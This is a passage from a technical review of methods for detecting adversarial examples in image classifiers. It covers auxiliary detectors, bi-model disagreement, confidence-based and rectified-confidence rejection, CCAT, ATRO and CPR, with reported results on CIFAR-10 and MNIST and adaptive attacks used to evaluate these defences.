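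The detector failed when the changes were smaller than in its training images. Gong and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 images that FGSM had altered by up to 0.03 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. It caught 99.97% of FGSM images at that setting and all of them at 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.30% at 0.01. Metzen and colleagues found a milder form of this asymmetry, in which detectors trained on large changes often miss smaller ones, while those trained on small changes cope with larger ones.

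Gong and colleagues' detector didn't transfer between FGSM and JSMA in either direction, whereas Grosse and colleagues had found that training on JSMA also protected against FGSM. Training on both attacks raised Gong and colleagues' detector above 99% on each. They compare the two sets of attacked images to two unrelated collections of photographs, because a network can learn both but learning one helps little with the other. This limits the first argument for auxiliary models, since the detector did find differences that nobody had specified, but many of them were specific to one attack at one perturbation budget.

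Ordinary inputs can also differ from a detector's training data. *Shapes are not enough* (2026) describes a particle physics detector trained only on simulated collisions. When researchers tested it on real, unaltered collisions that the CMS experiment recorded in 2012, it accepted only about 80% of them at strict thresholds.

### Disagreement between two classifiers

The second model can do the same task as the first instead of learning what attacks look like in the pixels, and the system can flag an input when the two disagree. Monteiro, Albuquerque and colleagues (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Examples Detection Based on Bi-model Decision Mismatch*, train two classifiers with different architectures on the same task. For CIFAR-10 these are a VGG16 and a ResNet50, each about 92% accurate. A support vector machine, a simple conventional classifier, uses the ten class probabilities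 from each network to classify the input as an attack or not. It has to learn this from attack examples because the networks sometimes disagree about ordinary images too.

When training and testing used the same gradient attack, the detector was 91% to 93% accurate. This is lower than Gong and colleagues' figure, but accuracy changed much less on new attacks. On CIFAR-10, it stayed between 89% and 93% for every pairing of FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool. On MNIST, it fell to 78% for a detector trained on FGSM and tested on JSMA, and was at least 87% for the other pairings. Detectors trained on cruder damage transferred less well, and one trained on blurred MNIST images was only 54% accurate on DeepFool.

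The experiment's design made the two networks likely to disagree. For each image, Monteiro and colleagues picked one network at random, attacked only that network, and stopped increasing the size of the perturbation as soon as it misclassified the image. The other network then received the same altered image, which was not designed to fool it and had been changed only as much as was needed to fool the first.

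In *Adversarial Detector with Robust Classifier*, Osakabe, Aprilpyone and colleagues (2022) train a detector on the logits of two deliberately different classifiers. One is a naturally trained ResNet-18, and the other has the same architecture but takes only scrambled images as input. The system cuts each image into small blocks and shuffles the pixel values inside every block in an order set by a secret key. The second classifier's robustness comes from this key, not from adversarial training. Osakabe and colleagues prefer logits to probabilities because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, which discards information.

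The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 and those of the Mahalanobis detector in the same test. The detectors were trained and tested on the same attack.

| | Ordinary | FGSM | PGD | CW | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the plain classifier | 95.2% | 55.7% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.4% |
| Accuracy of the keyed classifier | 91.6% | 81.2% | 88.2% | 91.1% | 74.3% |
| AUROC of the paired detector | – | 0.805 | 1.000 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
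| AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector | – | 0.994 | 0.983 | 0.727 | 0.921 |

The paired detector does worst on FGSM, the weakest of the four attacks. Osakabe and colleagues explain that the detector depends on a difference between the two classifiers, which is smallest under FGSM. The classifiers' accuracies are 25.5 percentage points apart on FGSM images and at least 63.9 points apart on the others. The plain classifier still gets more than half of the FGSM images right, and the keyed classifier usually gives the same label.

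Low detector scores on FGSM images reduce the AUROC even when the plain classifier gets those images right, so 0.805 probably understates how well the detector prevents errors. Still, the plain classifier got 44.3% of the FGSM images wrong, and we can't tell from the AUROC how many of those the detector would have caught.

The detector was also weakest on FGSM when it had trained only on CW. Its accuracy was 96.1% on PGD and 94.0% on JSMA but 55.3% on FGSM, barely better than guessing. The Mahalanobis detector, given the same training, did much better on FGSM (97.1%) than on JSMA (69.5%). FGSM changes every pixel by the full budget, which leaves a strong trace in the activations even when it doesn't change the answer.

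### Regenerating the input from its label

Another use of a second model is to check whether the picture matches the label. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *MixDefense*, combine two detectors. The first measures how noisy the image is and catches large changes. The second, ContraNet, is for changes too small to register as noise, and it works in three steps:

1. The classifier assigns the input a label.
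2. An encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, and a generator rebuilds the picture from those numbers and the predicted label.
3. A third network measures how much the rebuilt picture differs from the input, and the system refuses the input if the difference is too large.

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a stop sign so that the classifier labels it "30 km/h". The generator has learned only from ordinary pictures with their correct labels, so given the label "30 km/h", it draws something like a 30 km/h sign. The rebuilt picture does not look like the input. If the classifier had given the right label, the generator would have redrawn a stop sign.

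Comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel would work badly, because even a good reconstruction differs from the original in many small ways. ContraNet therefore learns its own measure of distance. For each ordinary image x, training uses a reconstruction x⁺ with the correct label and a reconstruction x⁻ with a wrong one. The network M converts each picture into a list of numbers, and training reduces

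$$\max\{d(M(x), M(x^+)) - d(M(x), M(x^-)) + m,\; 0\}$$

where d is an ordinary distance between lists and m is a fixed margin. The loss is zero once the wrong-label picture is farther from the original than the correct-label picture by at least m. With a margin of 1, distances of 0.2 and 1.5 give a loss of 0, and distances of 0.8 and 1.0 give a loss of 0.8.

Unlike the other designs in this section, ContraNet doesn't require attack examples. Yang and colleagues report that ContraNet alone averaged above 90% accuracy across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. It also tends to reject ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong, since the predicted labels don't match the content of those images either. They consider this a benefit.

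MixDefense as a whole reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 94.3% to 90.3%. The drop was only one percentage point on traffic signs, where every member of a class looks much the same. Yang and colleagues expect ContraNet to do worse on ImageNet, where classes are less distinct and some images could reasonably have several labels, which makes it hard to show with a generated image that a label is wrong.

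### A detector built on a pre-trained encoder

A detector can also start from a large model that someone else has trained. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection*, use CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP converts a picture and a sentence into two lists of numbers that are close together if the sentence fits the picture. Zhang and colleagues keep CLIP's weights fixed and train a small two-layer network that adjusts the numbers for the picture. They also train a set of vectors that go in front of the words "Clean" and "Adversarial" before CLIP processes them. The detector chooses whichever word fits the picture better. It has 0.59 million trainable weights, compared with 11.18 million for a ResNet-18.

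Zhang and colleagues say they aim to model what ordinary pictures look like, so that any new attack stands out. Their detector has a new starting point, but it still learns from labelled examples of both classes, as Gong and colleagues' did.

They tested the detector on photographs of faces with eight gradient attacks, most of them variants of FGSM or PGD. After training on FGSM alone, it averaged 99.80% accuracy on other gradient attacks, according to their text. In their table, the average is 99.55% for the six attacks other than FGSM and TIPIM. On TIPIM, which hides a person's identity from face recognition, accuracy was 94.47% and macro-F1 was 84.39%.

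The two TIPIM figures differ so much because one class was much rarer than the other in the test. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its inputs that the detector identifies with the share of the detector's verdicts for that class that are correct. Macro-F1 weights the two classes' F1 scores equally, while accuracy mostly reflects the common class. An accuracy of 94.47% and a macro-F1 of 84.39% imply an F1 of about 70% for the rarer class.

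Detection again depended on how similar the test attack was to the training attack and how much it changed the input. A detector trained on TIFGSM, the attack whose results most resembled TIPIM's, had a macro-F1 of 96.69% on TIPIM. The FGSM-trained detector scored 98.76% on TIPIM in a second round of tests, apparently with the budget raised from 5/255 to 10/255. The earlier low score came from the smaller changes, as it had for Gong and colleagues.

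Zhang and colleagues report tests against zero-knowledge attackers only. An attacker who set out to evade the detector would already have access to nearly all of its weights, because they come from CLIP and OpenAI has published them.

### Whether two models are harder to fool than one

Metzen and colleagues give the usual argument for a second model. The inputs that fool both the classifier and the detector are a subset of those that fool the classifier, and they expect this subset to be small. It is certainly a subset, but its size depends on how the two models' errors are related:

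$$P(\text{fools both}) = P(\text{fools classifier}) \times P(\text{fools detector} \mid \text{fools classifier})$$

Suppose an attack fools each model on 30% of images. If the models' errors are independent, it fools both on 9%. If they fail on exactly the same images, it fools both on 30%, so adding the second model doesn't help.

There are good reasons to doubt that the two models are independent. Training on the same images pushes both models toward the same features, including the fragile ones that attackers exploit. Using separate data may not prevent this. Metzen and colleagues mention an earlier finding that adversarial examples transfer between networks trained on disjoint sets of images. Transferred PGD inputs also fooled the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, though less often than inputs computed on its own weights.

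A system that looks for disagreement has some extra protection, because the attack must make both classifiers give the same wrong answer, and a transferred attack may produce two different ones. The keyed classifier of Osakabe and colleagues is the best sign that a defender can deliberately make two classifiers err differently. PGD reduced the plain classifier's accuracy to 10.0%, but the keyed classifier's accuracy was only 3.4 points lower on PGD images than on ordinary ones. These figures suggest that the attack did not target the keyed classifier, so they show how far errors transfer when the attacker isn't trying to fool both.

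An informed attacker doesn't rely on accidents and can search for inputs that fool both models, however few there are. Metzen and colleagues ran such a search against their own detector by adding a second term to BIM:

$$x'_{k+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x'_k + \alpha[(1-\sigma)\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{cls}}(x'_k, y)) + \sigma\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\mathrm{det}}(x'_k, 1))]\}$$

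The first term raises the classifier's loss on the correct class y. The second raises the detector's loss on the label 1, which stands for "adversarial", so the detector is less likely to flag the image. The attacker sets the balance between the two terms with σ. The attack is plain BIM when σ is 0 and uses only the detector's loss when σ is 1.

With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the detector did little better than chance while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. The attack changed no pixel value by more than 1 out of 255. Metzen and colleagues raised detection above 70% by training the detector against this kind of attack. Carlini and Wagner later defeated the original design. They could also evade a second detector of the same kind with access only to the first.

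Two teams report that their detectors withstood attacks designed to fool them, but both teams used FGSM or a close variant for those attacks. Gong and colleagues took images that already fooled the classifier and altered them again to fool the detector, which still rejected all of them. The second alteration may have added more of the pattern the detector had learned to recognise. The detector also rejected nearly all of the ordinary images they altered in the same way. Gong and colleagues don't consider this a problem because they aim to block attacks, but an attacker could use it to get honest users' images rejected.

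Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't use gradients against the classifier and ContraNet together, because the only link between them is the predicted label, and the step that picks the label has no useful gradient. But an attacker can choose a wrong label in advance and hold it fixed, then get gradients from both models for the same image. In a case study, Yang and colleagues fixed the label and used FGSM to attack ContraNet's generator. They tried to make it redraw a stop sign while giving it a different label, but it kept drawing the sign that the label named. They didn't combine this with an attack on the classifier, so the test doesn't show whether a longer joint search would succeed.

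## The view that a system should refuse likely errors, and what adversarial training changes

Most of the detectors described so far try to separate attacked inputs from ordinary ones. With a naturally trained classifier, this is almost the same task as separating wrong answers from right ones, because a strong attack nearly always succeeds. The two tasks differ more after adversarial training, because the classifier then gets many attacked inputs right. In *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) attacked two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of PGD. The naturally trained network classified 0.22% of the attacked images correctly, and the adversarially trained one 53.58%.

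A perfect detector of attacks would work badly for the adversarially trained network, because it would refuse the more than half of attacked images that the network gets right and accept the roughly 17% of ordinary images that it gets wrong. Pang and colleagues conclude that the system should refuse inputs that the classifier is likely to get wrong, whatever the cause.

### Refusing on low confidence

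The simplest sign of a likely error is low confidence. Pang and colleagues chose a threshold that refuses at most 5% of correctly classified inputs, then measured accuracy on the inputs that remained. They call this a 95% true positive rate, where a "positive" is a correct answer that the system accepts, not an attack that it refuses. They also tried refusing inputs based on true confidence, the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. A system in use can't compute this because the correct class is unknown, so the last column of the table is an ideal to aim for.

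| Classifier and inputs | Accuracy with no refusals | After refusing on confidence | After refusing on true confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturally trained, ordinary images | 95.36% | 98.40% | 100.0% |
| Naturally trained, PGD images | 0.22% | 0.18% | 100.0% |
| Adversarially trained, ordinary images | 82.67% | 87.39% | 96.55% |
| Adversarially trained, PGD images | 53.58% | 57.23% | 88.75% |

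On ordinary images, confidence separates right answers from errors better in the naturally trained network than in the adversarially trained one. The figures imply that a threshold refusing exactly 5% of the naturally trained network's right answers would also refuse about 68% of its errors. For the adversarially trained network, the same calculation gives about 35%.

Under attack, the naturally trained network's confidence is useless for identifying errors. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, so the network ends up assigning high confidence to the wrong class. The few images it still classifies correctly are probably ones that the attack pushed close to a class boundary, where confidence is low, which would explain why refusing low-confidence inputs made accuracy slightly worse. For the adversarially trained network, refusing low-confidence inputs raises accuracy by only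 3.65 percentage points, and about 43% of the answers the system gives are still wrong.

### Why confident errors become rarer

Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, explain why adversarial training should make confidence more informative. Their proof relies only on the training objective of Mądry and colleagues and the usual cross-entropy loss, which is −ln of the probability the model gives the correct class.

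For an image x with correct class y, the worst-case loss is the highest loss that any allowed alteration produces. Suppose the average of this worst-case loss over all images is at most ε, where ε is a loss and not a perturbation budget. Now suppose the network gives some wrong class a probability of at least p on an altered image x′ within the budget around x. The probabilities add up to 1, so y gets at most 1 − p. The loss at x′, and therefore the worst-case loss for x, is at least −ln(1 − p).

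If a share q of all images have such a confident error nearby, those images alone contribute at least q × (−ln(1 − p)) to the average. The other images can't bring the average down below that, because a loss is never negative. The average is at most ε, so

$$q = \Pr\left[\exists\, x' \text{ within the budget},\; y' \neq y:\; F(x')_{y'} \geq p\right] \;\leq\; \frac{\varepsilon}{-\ln(1-p)}$$

With ε = 0.7, at most about 30% of images can have a wrong answer nearby with 90% confidence, and at most about 15% can have one with 99% confidence. A wrong answer of any confidence, however, requires only that the correct class have a probability of at most 1/2, which means a loss of at least 0.69. Dividing 0.7 by 0.69 gives a bound just above 100%. A network could therefore have a wrong answer near every image but few very confident ones, in which case refusing low-confidence answers would help.

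With cross-entropy, the bound keeps shrinking as p approaches 1, because the loss grows without limit as the correct class's probability approaches zero. A squared loss instead gives a bound of ε/p², which never falls below ε.

The bound depends on the true average loss over new images under the strongest possible attack. Adversarial training lowers only the loss on training images altered by PGD, so the real ε may be considerably higher than the training loss suggests. The network of Mądry and colleagues classified at most 45.8% of test images correctly after a 20-step PGD attack. At least 54.2% of images can therefore be misclassified after a change within the budget, and each has a worst-case loss of at least 0.69, so ε for that network is at least 0.38. Natural training doesn't limit the worst-case loss, so the bound gives a naturally trained network no useful protection.

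### How well the prediction holds up

Wu and colleagues tested the prediction on two CIFAR-10 networks, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network and a naturally trained version of it. They searched for changes of at most 0.03 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that would make the network assign at least 90% confidence to a wrong class. They found such a change for 277 of 300 images on the naturally trained network, but for only 26 of 300 on the adversarially trained one.

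They then measured how much refusing low-confidence inputs helps against an attacker who knows the system does this. They started with 1,000 images that the network classified correctly. For each wrong class, they ran 100 steps of PGD from ten random starting points to make the network as confident as possible in that class, then kept the most confident error. The table shows the share of images for which the attack produced a wrong answer that the system accepted.

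| Network and largest change per pixel | No refusals | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.95 | Threshold 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained, 0.010 | 11% | 2.2% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarially trained, 0.015 | 14% | 5.4% | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Adversarially trained, 0.020 | 21.7% | 14.7% | 9% | 3.8% |
| Adversarially trained, 0.030 | 34.7% | 29.7% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Naturally trained, 0.010 | 99.3% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 98.9% |

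Even a 99% threshold stopped almost no errors on the naturally trained network at the smallest budget. On the adversarially trained network, the same threshold stopped every error the attack had found, but it also refused more than a quarter of the ordinary images that the network classified correctly. The 90% threshold refused 10% to 13% of them. Both refusal rates are far above the 1% false positive rate at which Carlini and Wagner ask researchers to report results.

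Refusal helped much less as the change per pixel approached 0.03, roughly the budget the network had been trained for. At that budget, the 90% threshold prevented only about one error in seven. Wu and colleagues suggest that PGD may explore only a small part of the allowed region during training, so confidence is well behaved only in that part. They also suggest that the region may be too large to expect good behaviour everywhere, since an attacker allowed to change every pixel by 0.03 can add something close to random noise. They didn't test either explanation. They propose training the network to be confident within a small radius, such as 0.01, and to lose confidence beyond it.

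They also tried to correct errors instead of refusing them, by searching around each input for the point where the network is most confident and returning its label there. With a budget of 0.01 for both the attacker and the search, this corrected 94 of the 352 altered images that the network had misclassified, but introduced errors on 27 of the 8,648 altered images it had classified correctly.

### Density and dimension on an adversarially trained network

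Adversarial training may make confidence more useful, but Pang and colleagues found that this benefit did not extend to detectors that look for a trace in the network's activations. Using an adversarially trained ResNet-18, they computed several scores for ordinary CIFAR-10 images and for images altered by 100 steps of PGD within an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Score | AUROC on ordinary images | AUROC on attacked images |
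|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.618 | 0.588 |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) | 0.712 | 0.660 |
| Gaussian classes, one shared covariance | 0.453 | 0.461 |
| Gaussian classes, a separate covariance for each | 0.664 | 0.589 |
| Confidence | 0.857 | 0.768 |

The 0.660 isn't comparable with the AUROC of 0.989 that Ma and colleagues had reported for LID against CW on CIFAR-10, because the two figures measure different things. Ma and colleagues measured how well LID separates attacked images from unattacked ones. Pang and colleagues give an AUROC for ordinary images alone, so it must measure how well a score separates images that the network gets right from images that it gets wrong. An attacked image that the network classifies correctly should get a high suspicion score if the goal is to detect attacks, but a low one if the goal is to detect errors.

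The detectors also differ, because Pang and colleagues used each statistic by itself, without the logistic regression that the original detectors trained on attack examples. They did adjust the settings. On ten-step PGD, LID scored between 0.590 and 0.661 for every number of neighbours from 100 to 2,000, so a poor choice of that number is unlikely to explain the result.

The test does show that these statistics are much worse than confidence at finding this network's errors. The attack accounts for little of their weakness, since density scores only 0.618 even on unaltered images. The pattern also held for a larger network and for CIFAR-100. On the larger network, LID scored 0.690 on CIFAR-10 images under a ten-step attack, while the method that Pang and colleagues propose scored 0.783.

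The test doesn't establish that adversarial training caused the weakness. Pang and colleagues give no density or LID score for a naturally trained network on the same task, so these results can't show how much adversarial training affected the scores. Their explanation is that a density estimate or a Gaussian model fits irregularly shaped classes badly. In a two-dimensional map of the activations, the classes are much more irregular for the adversarially trained network than for the naturally trained one. Such maps distort distances, so they are weak evidence by themselves. The table gives the explanation some indirect support, because giving each class its own covariance raised the Gaussian score from 0.461 to 0.589.

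Another possibility is that an attack moves the activations less after adversarial training, because the training rewards a network for giving the same answer for altered and original images. This would make attacks harder to detect, but it wouldn't explain why density is also poor at finding errors on ordinary images.

### Rectified confidence

Pang and colleagues propose to estimate true confidence, the ideal score in the last column of their first test. They begin with a lemma that, among inputs with confidence above 1/2, true confidence is above 1/2 for every correctly classified input and below 1/2 for every misclassified one, so it would separate the two groups.

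The proof has two cases. If the classifier is right, its predicted class is the correct one, so true confidence equals confidence, which is above 1/2. If the classifier is wrong, its predicted class has a probability above 1/2, which leaves less than 1/2 for the correct class. This holds whether the error comes from an attack, a blurred photograph or an ordinary mistake.

To estimate true confidence without the label, they attach a small two-layer network to the classifier's last hidden layer. It outputs a correction A(x) between 0 and 1, and the rectified confidence is

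$$R(x) = c(x) \cdot A(x)$$

where c(x) is the ordinary confidence. The ideal correction is 1 when the classifier is right. When it is wrong, the ideal correction is the correct class's probability divided by the confidence. If the classifier gives a wrong class 0.8 and the correct class 0.1, the correction should be 0.125, which reduces the rectified confidence to 0.1. The classifier and the small network train together on adversarial inputs, with an extra loss for any mismatch between rectified and true confidence. This adds about 1% to the training time.

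The estimate will have errors, so Pang and colleagues prove a second result that allows for them. Suppose A(x) is within ξ/2 of its ideal value, where ξ is at least 0 and less than 1, and suppose the system accepts only inputs with confidence c above 1/(2 − ξ). This condition is the same as c(1 − ξ/2) > 1/2. If the classifier is right, the ideal correction is 1, so

$$R(x) \geq c\left(1-\tfrac{\xi}{2}\right) > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

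If it is wrong, the correct class has a probability of at most 1 − c, and the error in A(x) can add at most cξ/2 to the rectified confidence:

$$R(x) \leq (1-c) + c\,\tfrac{\xi}{2} = 1 - c\left(1-\tfrac{\xi}{2}\right) < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

For example, with ξ = 0.5 the confidence must exceed about 0.67, and the correction may be off by up to 0.25. An input with confidence 0.8 then has a rectified confidence of at least 0.6 if the classifier is right and at most 0.4 if it is wrong.

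The guarantee applies only if the correction is accurate for the given input. Nobody can check this without knowing the correct class, and an attacker can search for inputs where the correction is wrong. A correction that is always 1/2 satisfies the accuracy condition with ξ = 1, but the guarantee would then require a confidence above 1, which is impossible. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only some inputs benefit, about half of the attacked images in one of their experiments.

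They also estimate how hard the correction is to learn. Getting within ξ/2 of the right value is like sorting inputs into 2/ξ classes, so ξ = 0.1 corresponds to a problem with 20 classes. Because a network that is 90% accurate on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 might be 70% accurate on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, they guess that the correction would be accurate enough on 70% to 90% of test images. This estimate rests on an analogy and applies to inputs like those in training. Keeping the correction accurate for every alteration within the budget is much harder, and they compare it to training a classifier with provable robustness.

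### What rectified confidence adds in practice

In most of their tests, Pang and colleagues use rectified confidence alone to decide which images to refuse, without the separate confidence threshold that the theorem requires. Under the 100-step PGD attack, using rectified confidence instead of ordinary confidence raised accuracy on accepted images from 57.30% to 58.21%, and AUROC from 0.768 to 0.776. The gain on ordinary images was smaller. They also tested ten kinds of non-adversarial damage, such as fog, frost and motion blur. On a network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on ordinary images against stable answers, rectified confidence did better than ordinary confidence on all ten, by 0.02 to 2.57 percentage points.

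On PGD images, where an altered image may still be classified correctly, refusals raised the system's accuracy by only a few points. Under AutoAttack, they raised it from 48.62% to 84.32%, but the score used to decide refusals had an easier task. AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to change the label, so all the correct answers were on unaltered images and all the altered images were misclassified. The score only had to separate unaltered images from successful attacks, which were not optimized for high confidence.

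An independent test did not reproduce the small advantage of rectified confidence over ordinary confidence. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) attacked the classifier and the refusal rule together. They used several attacks on each image and counted the defense as failing on that image if any attack succeeded. On CIFAR-10, for attacks within the budget used in training, robust accuracy with detection was 48.8% for rectified confidence and 50.0% for ordinary confidence on an adversarially trained network. Rectified confidence was also slightly behind on MNIST and SVHN. The figures come from 1,000 images per dataset, so the differences may be due to chance.

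### Training confidence to fall with distance

David Stutz, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele introduced confidence-calibrated adversarial training (CCAT) in 2020. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to be certain of the correct class for every altered image. CCAT uses label smoothing to spread more of the target probability over the other classes the more an attack has changed the image, so the network learns to be less certain. The system then refuses inputs for which the network's confidence is low. The researchers hoped that the network would continue this pattern beyond the changes used in training, so that the system would also refuse images altered by new and larger attacks. This is close to what Wu and colleagues had proposed.

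CCAT does have an advantage on larger changes. When Pang and colleagues doubled the PGD budget on CIFAR-10 to 16/255, CCAT was 45.12% accurate on accepted images, compared with 34.77% for ordinary adversarial training with the same kind of refusal. On MNIST, Chen and colleagues trained networks with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel and tested them with changes of up to 0.4. CCAT's robust accuracy with detection was 75.5%, compared with 0% for ordinary adversarial training with refusal based on confidence.

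Stronger attacks reduced CCAT's accuracy sharply. At the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, its accuracy on accepted images fell from 51.68% under 100-step PGD to 34.21% under an attack that tries each wrong class in turn. The accuracy of TRADES with refusal on confidence fell from 57.62% to 53.69%. Chen and colleagues measured CCAT's robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 at 27.7%, compared with 50.0% for ordinary adversarial training. They attribute CCAT's poor result to their use of stronger attacks than the version of PGD in the original CCAT experiments.

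Pang and colleagues give a possible reason for this weakness. Training controls the probability of the correct class, but at test time the system uses the highest probability of any class. When the network is wrong, these two probabilities differ, and training does not directly keep the highest one low.

### What a refusal should cost

Despite CCAT's good result on MNIST, Chen and colleagues found another problem. Changing each pixel by at most 0.02 was enough to make the system refuse 99.3% of the test images. Robust accuracy with detection doesn't count these refusals as failures, even though a person would see no difference between the original and altered images and a network could easily classify both. A self-driving car that refused to read a speed-limit sign because of such a change would need a human to take over unnecessarily.

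*ATRO*, a 2020 paper whose title stands for "adversarial training with a rejection option", builds a cost into the training. Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, train a classifier f and a refusal function r at the same time. With two classes, labelled −1 and +1, the loss for one input is

$$L(x,y) = \mathbb{1}\{y f(x) \leq 0 \text{ and } r(x) > 0\} + c\,\mathbb{1}\{r(x) \leq 0\}$$

An accepted error adds 1 to the loss, a refusal adds c, and an accepted right answer adds nothing. The value of c must be between 0 and 1/2. If it were 0, the system could avoid any loss by refusing everything. If it were more than 1/2, guessing would be better than refusing, because a random guess between two classes is wrong half the time. Training lowers the loss on the worst altered version of each image, so the simulated attacker works against both the classifier and the function that decides when to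 refuse. The loss has sudden jumps that make it unsuitable for gradient training, so Kato and colleagues replace it with a smoother upper bound.

Pang and colleagues tested ATRO, which trains a classifier and a rejection function together, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Among the images it accepted, it was 73.42% accurate on ordinary images and 36.04% accurate on images altered by the PGD attack. Ordinary adversarial training with a simple threshold for refusing low-confidence inputs did better in the same test, reaching 86.52% and 57.30%.

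Chen and colleagues make the penalty for refusing an image fall as the change to it gets larger, whereas a fixed penalty is the same for a barely altered image and a heavily altered one. One version applies the full penalty for an error to refusing any image within a chosen distance of the original, and no penalty beyond that distance. Another sets the penalty to (1 − r/ε)^t for a change of size r, where ε is the perturbation budget. With t = 2, the penalty is 0.81 for a change of a tenth of the budget and 0.25 for a change of half the budget.

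Different applications need different costs, so Chen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve. For each α between 0 and 1, it gives

$$A_\epsilon(f,\alpha) = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\max\left(\max_{d(x,x') \leq \alpha\epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x') \neq y\},\; \max_{d(x,x'') \leq \epsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(x'') \notin \{y,\bot\}\}\right)\right]$$

Within αε of the original, the system must give the right answer. Between αε and ε, it may give the right answer or refuse. The measure is robust accuracy with detection at α = 0 and ordinary robust accuracy at α = 1, where refusal never counts as a success. On MNIST with ε = 0.4, CCAT's score falls from 75.5% at α = 0 to 0.6% at α = 0.05.

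### Refusing inputs near a class boundary

Chen and colleagues also show how a system could do well over most of this curve. Suppose a classifier is right on every ordinary image, and every image is at least three quarters of the budget away from the nearest class boundary. Without refusals, an attacker who uses the full budget may be able to push any image across the boundary. Suppose the system instead refuses any input within a quarter of the budget from the boundary. A change of less than half the budget leaves an image more than a quarter of the budget from the boundary, so the system still accepts and correctly classifies it. A full-budget change can take an image at most a quarter of the budget past the boundary, so the system refuses any image that crosses.

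Chen and colleagues' method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), runs a short PGD attack on every input, because measuring the exact distance to a boundary is usually infeasible. If the attack can change the label within a small radius, the system refuses the input. For CIFAR-10, the radius is 0.0055, or about 1.4/255, and the attack takes ten steps. They chose the radius so that the system would refuse about 5% of the ordinary images that the classifier gets right, and used the same rate to set the thresholds for the other methods.

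They designed attacks specifically against CPR. The check's result depends on a whole attack run, so it has no convenient gradient, and they used an approximate one. The table shows robust accuracy with detection under the strongest combination of attacks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | MNIST, 0.3 | MNIST, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, refusal on confidence | 50.0% | 10.5% | 91.6% | 0% |
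| Adversarial training, CPR | 56.7% | 17.1% | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| TRADES, refusal on confidence | 50.0% | 15.1% | 94.0% | 0% |
| TRADES, CPR | 57.1% | 21.9% | 95.8% | 86.7% |

The MNIST results fit the theory closely. The networks had learned to resist changes of up to 0.3, so most class boundaries were probably just beyond that distance. An attack with a budget of 0.4 can go only about 0.1 past such a boundary, and 0.1 is the radius CPR checks on MNIST. The network may already be confident in the wrong class that far past the boundary, which would explain why refusing low-confidence inputs fails completely.

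On CIFAR-10 the improvement is about seven percentage points, and it barely changes when refusing slightly altered images is penalized. CPR did worse than refusing based on confidence in one setting, MNIST at the 0.3 budget with a penalty that falls gradually. In that setting, the networks can correctly classify most altered images, and CPR refuses many of them unnecessarily.

### Counting the steps of an attack

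An earlier detector uses a similar idea to look for attacks rather than errors. In *Attack as Defense*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2021) argue that training moves ordinary images away from class boundaries, while an attacker who wants the smallest change stops just after crossing one. An attacked image should then be easier to attack again. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, they estimated that the smallest ℓ2 change needed to alter the label averaged 0.385 for ordinary images, 0.274 for FGSM images and 0.0005 for CW images.

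That estimate took about 19 minutes per image, so the detector runs a standard attack such as BIM and counts the steps the attack needs to change the label. This version needs no attack examples; the defender first records the counts for 1,000 ordinary images. If those counts follow a bell curve, refusing any image whose count is more than 1.28 standard deviations below the average gives a false positive rate of 10%.

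Zhao and colleagues first tested the step count without adversarial training, against attackers who did not know about the detector. On a CIFAR-10 network with an accuracy of 80.3%, counting BIM steps gave an AUROC of 0.998 against CW, 0.955 against JSMA and 0.712 against FGSM. LID scored 0.980, 0.948 and 0.789 on the same images. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low FGSM score to the network, because ordinary images were also easy to attack on it. On a more accurate network, the score against FGSM rose to 0.899, but the score against CW fell to 0.918. They suggest that adversarial training would also help by making ordinary images harder to attack.

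Their test on an adversarially trained network uses a different attack and a different measure, so it can't show whether the AUROC would rise. They attacked Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with CW, limiting the ℓ2 length of the change to 1.6. To evade detection by step count, they raised κ, the margin by which the wrong class must lead. On a network without adversarial training, raising κ from 0 to 8 had increased the average number of steps from 1.4 to about 34, but also more than doubled the size of the change.

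Without a detector, the attack on the adversarially trained network succeeded on 72% of images at κ = 0, 21% at κ = 10 and none at κ = 15 or above. With the detector, it succeeded on none at κ = 0 and at most 3% at any setting. Attacks that barely crossed a boundary were easy to detect, and those that went further usually exceeded the limit on changes to the image. Adversarial training makes this trade-off harder for the attacker because even reaching the boundary takes a larger change.

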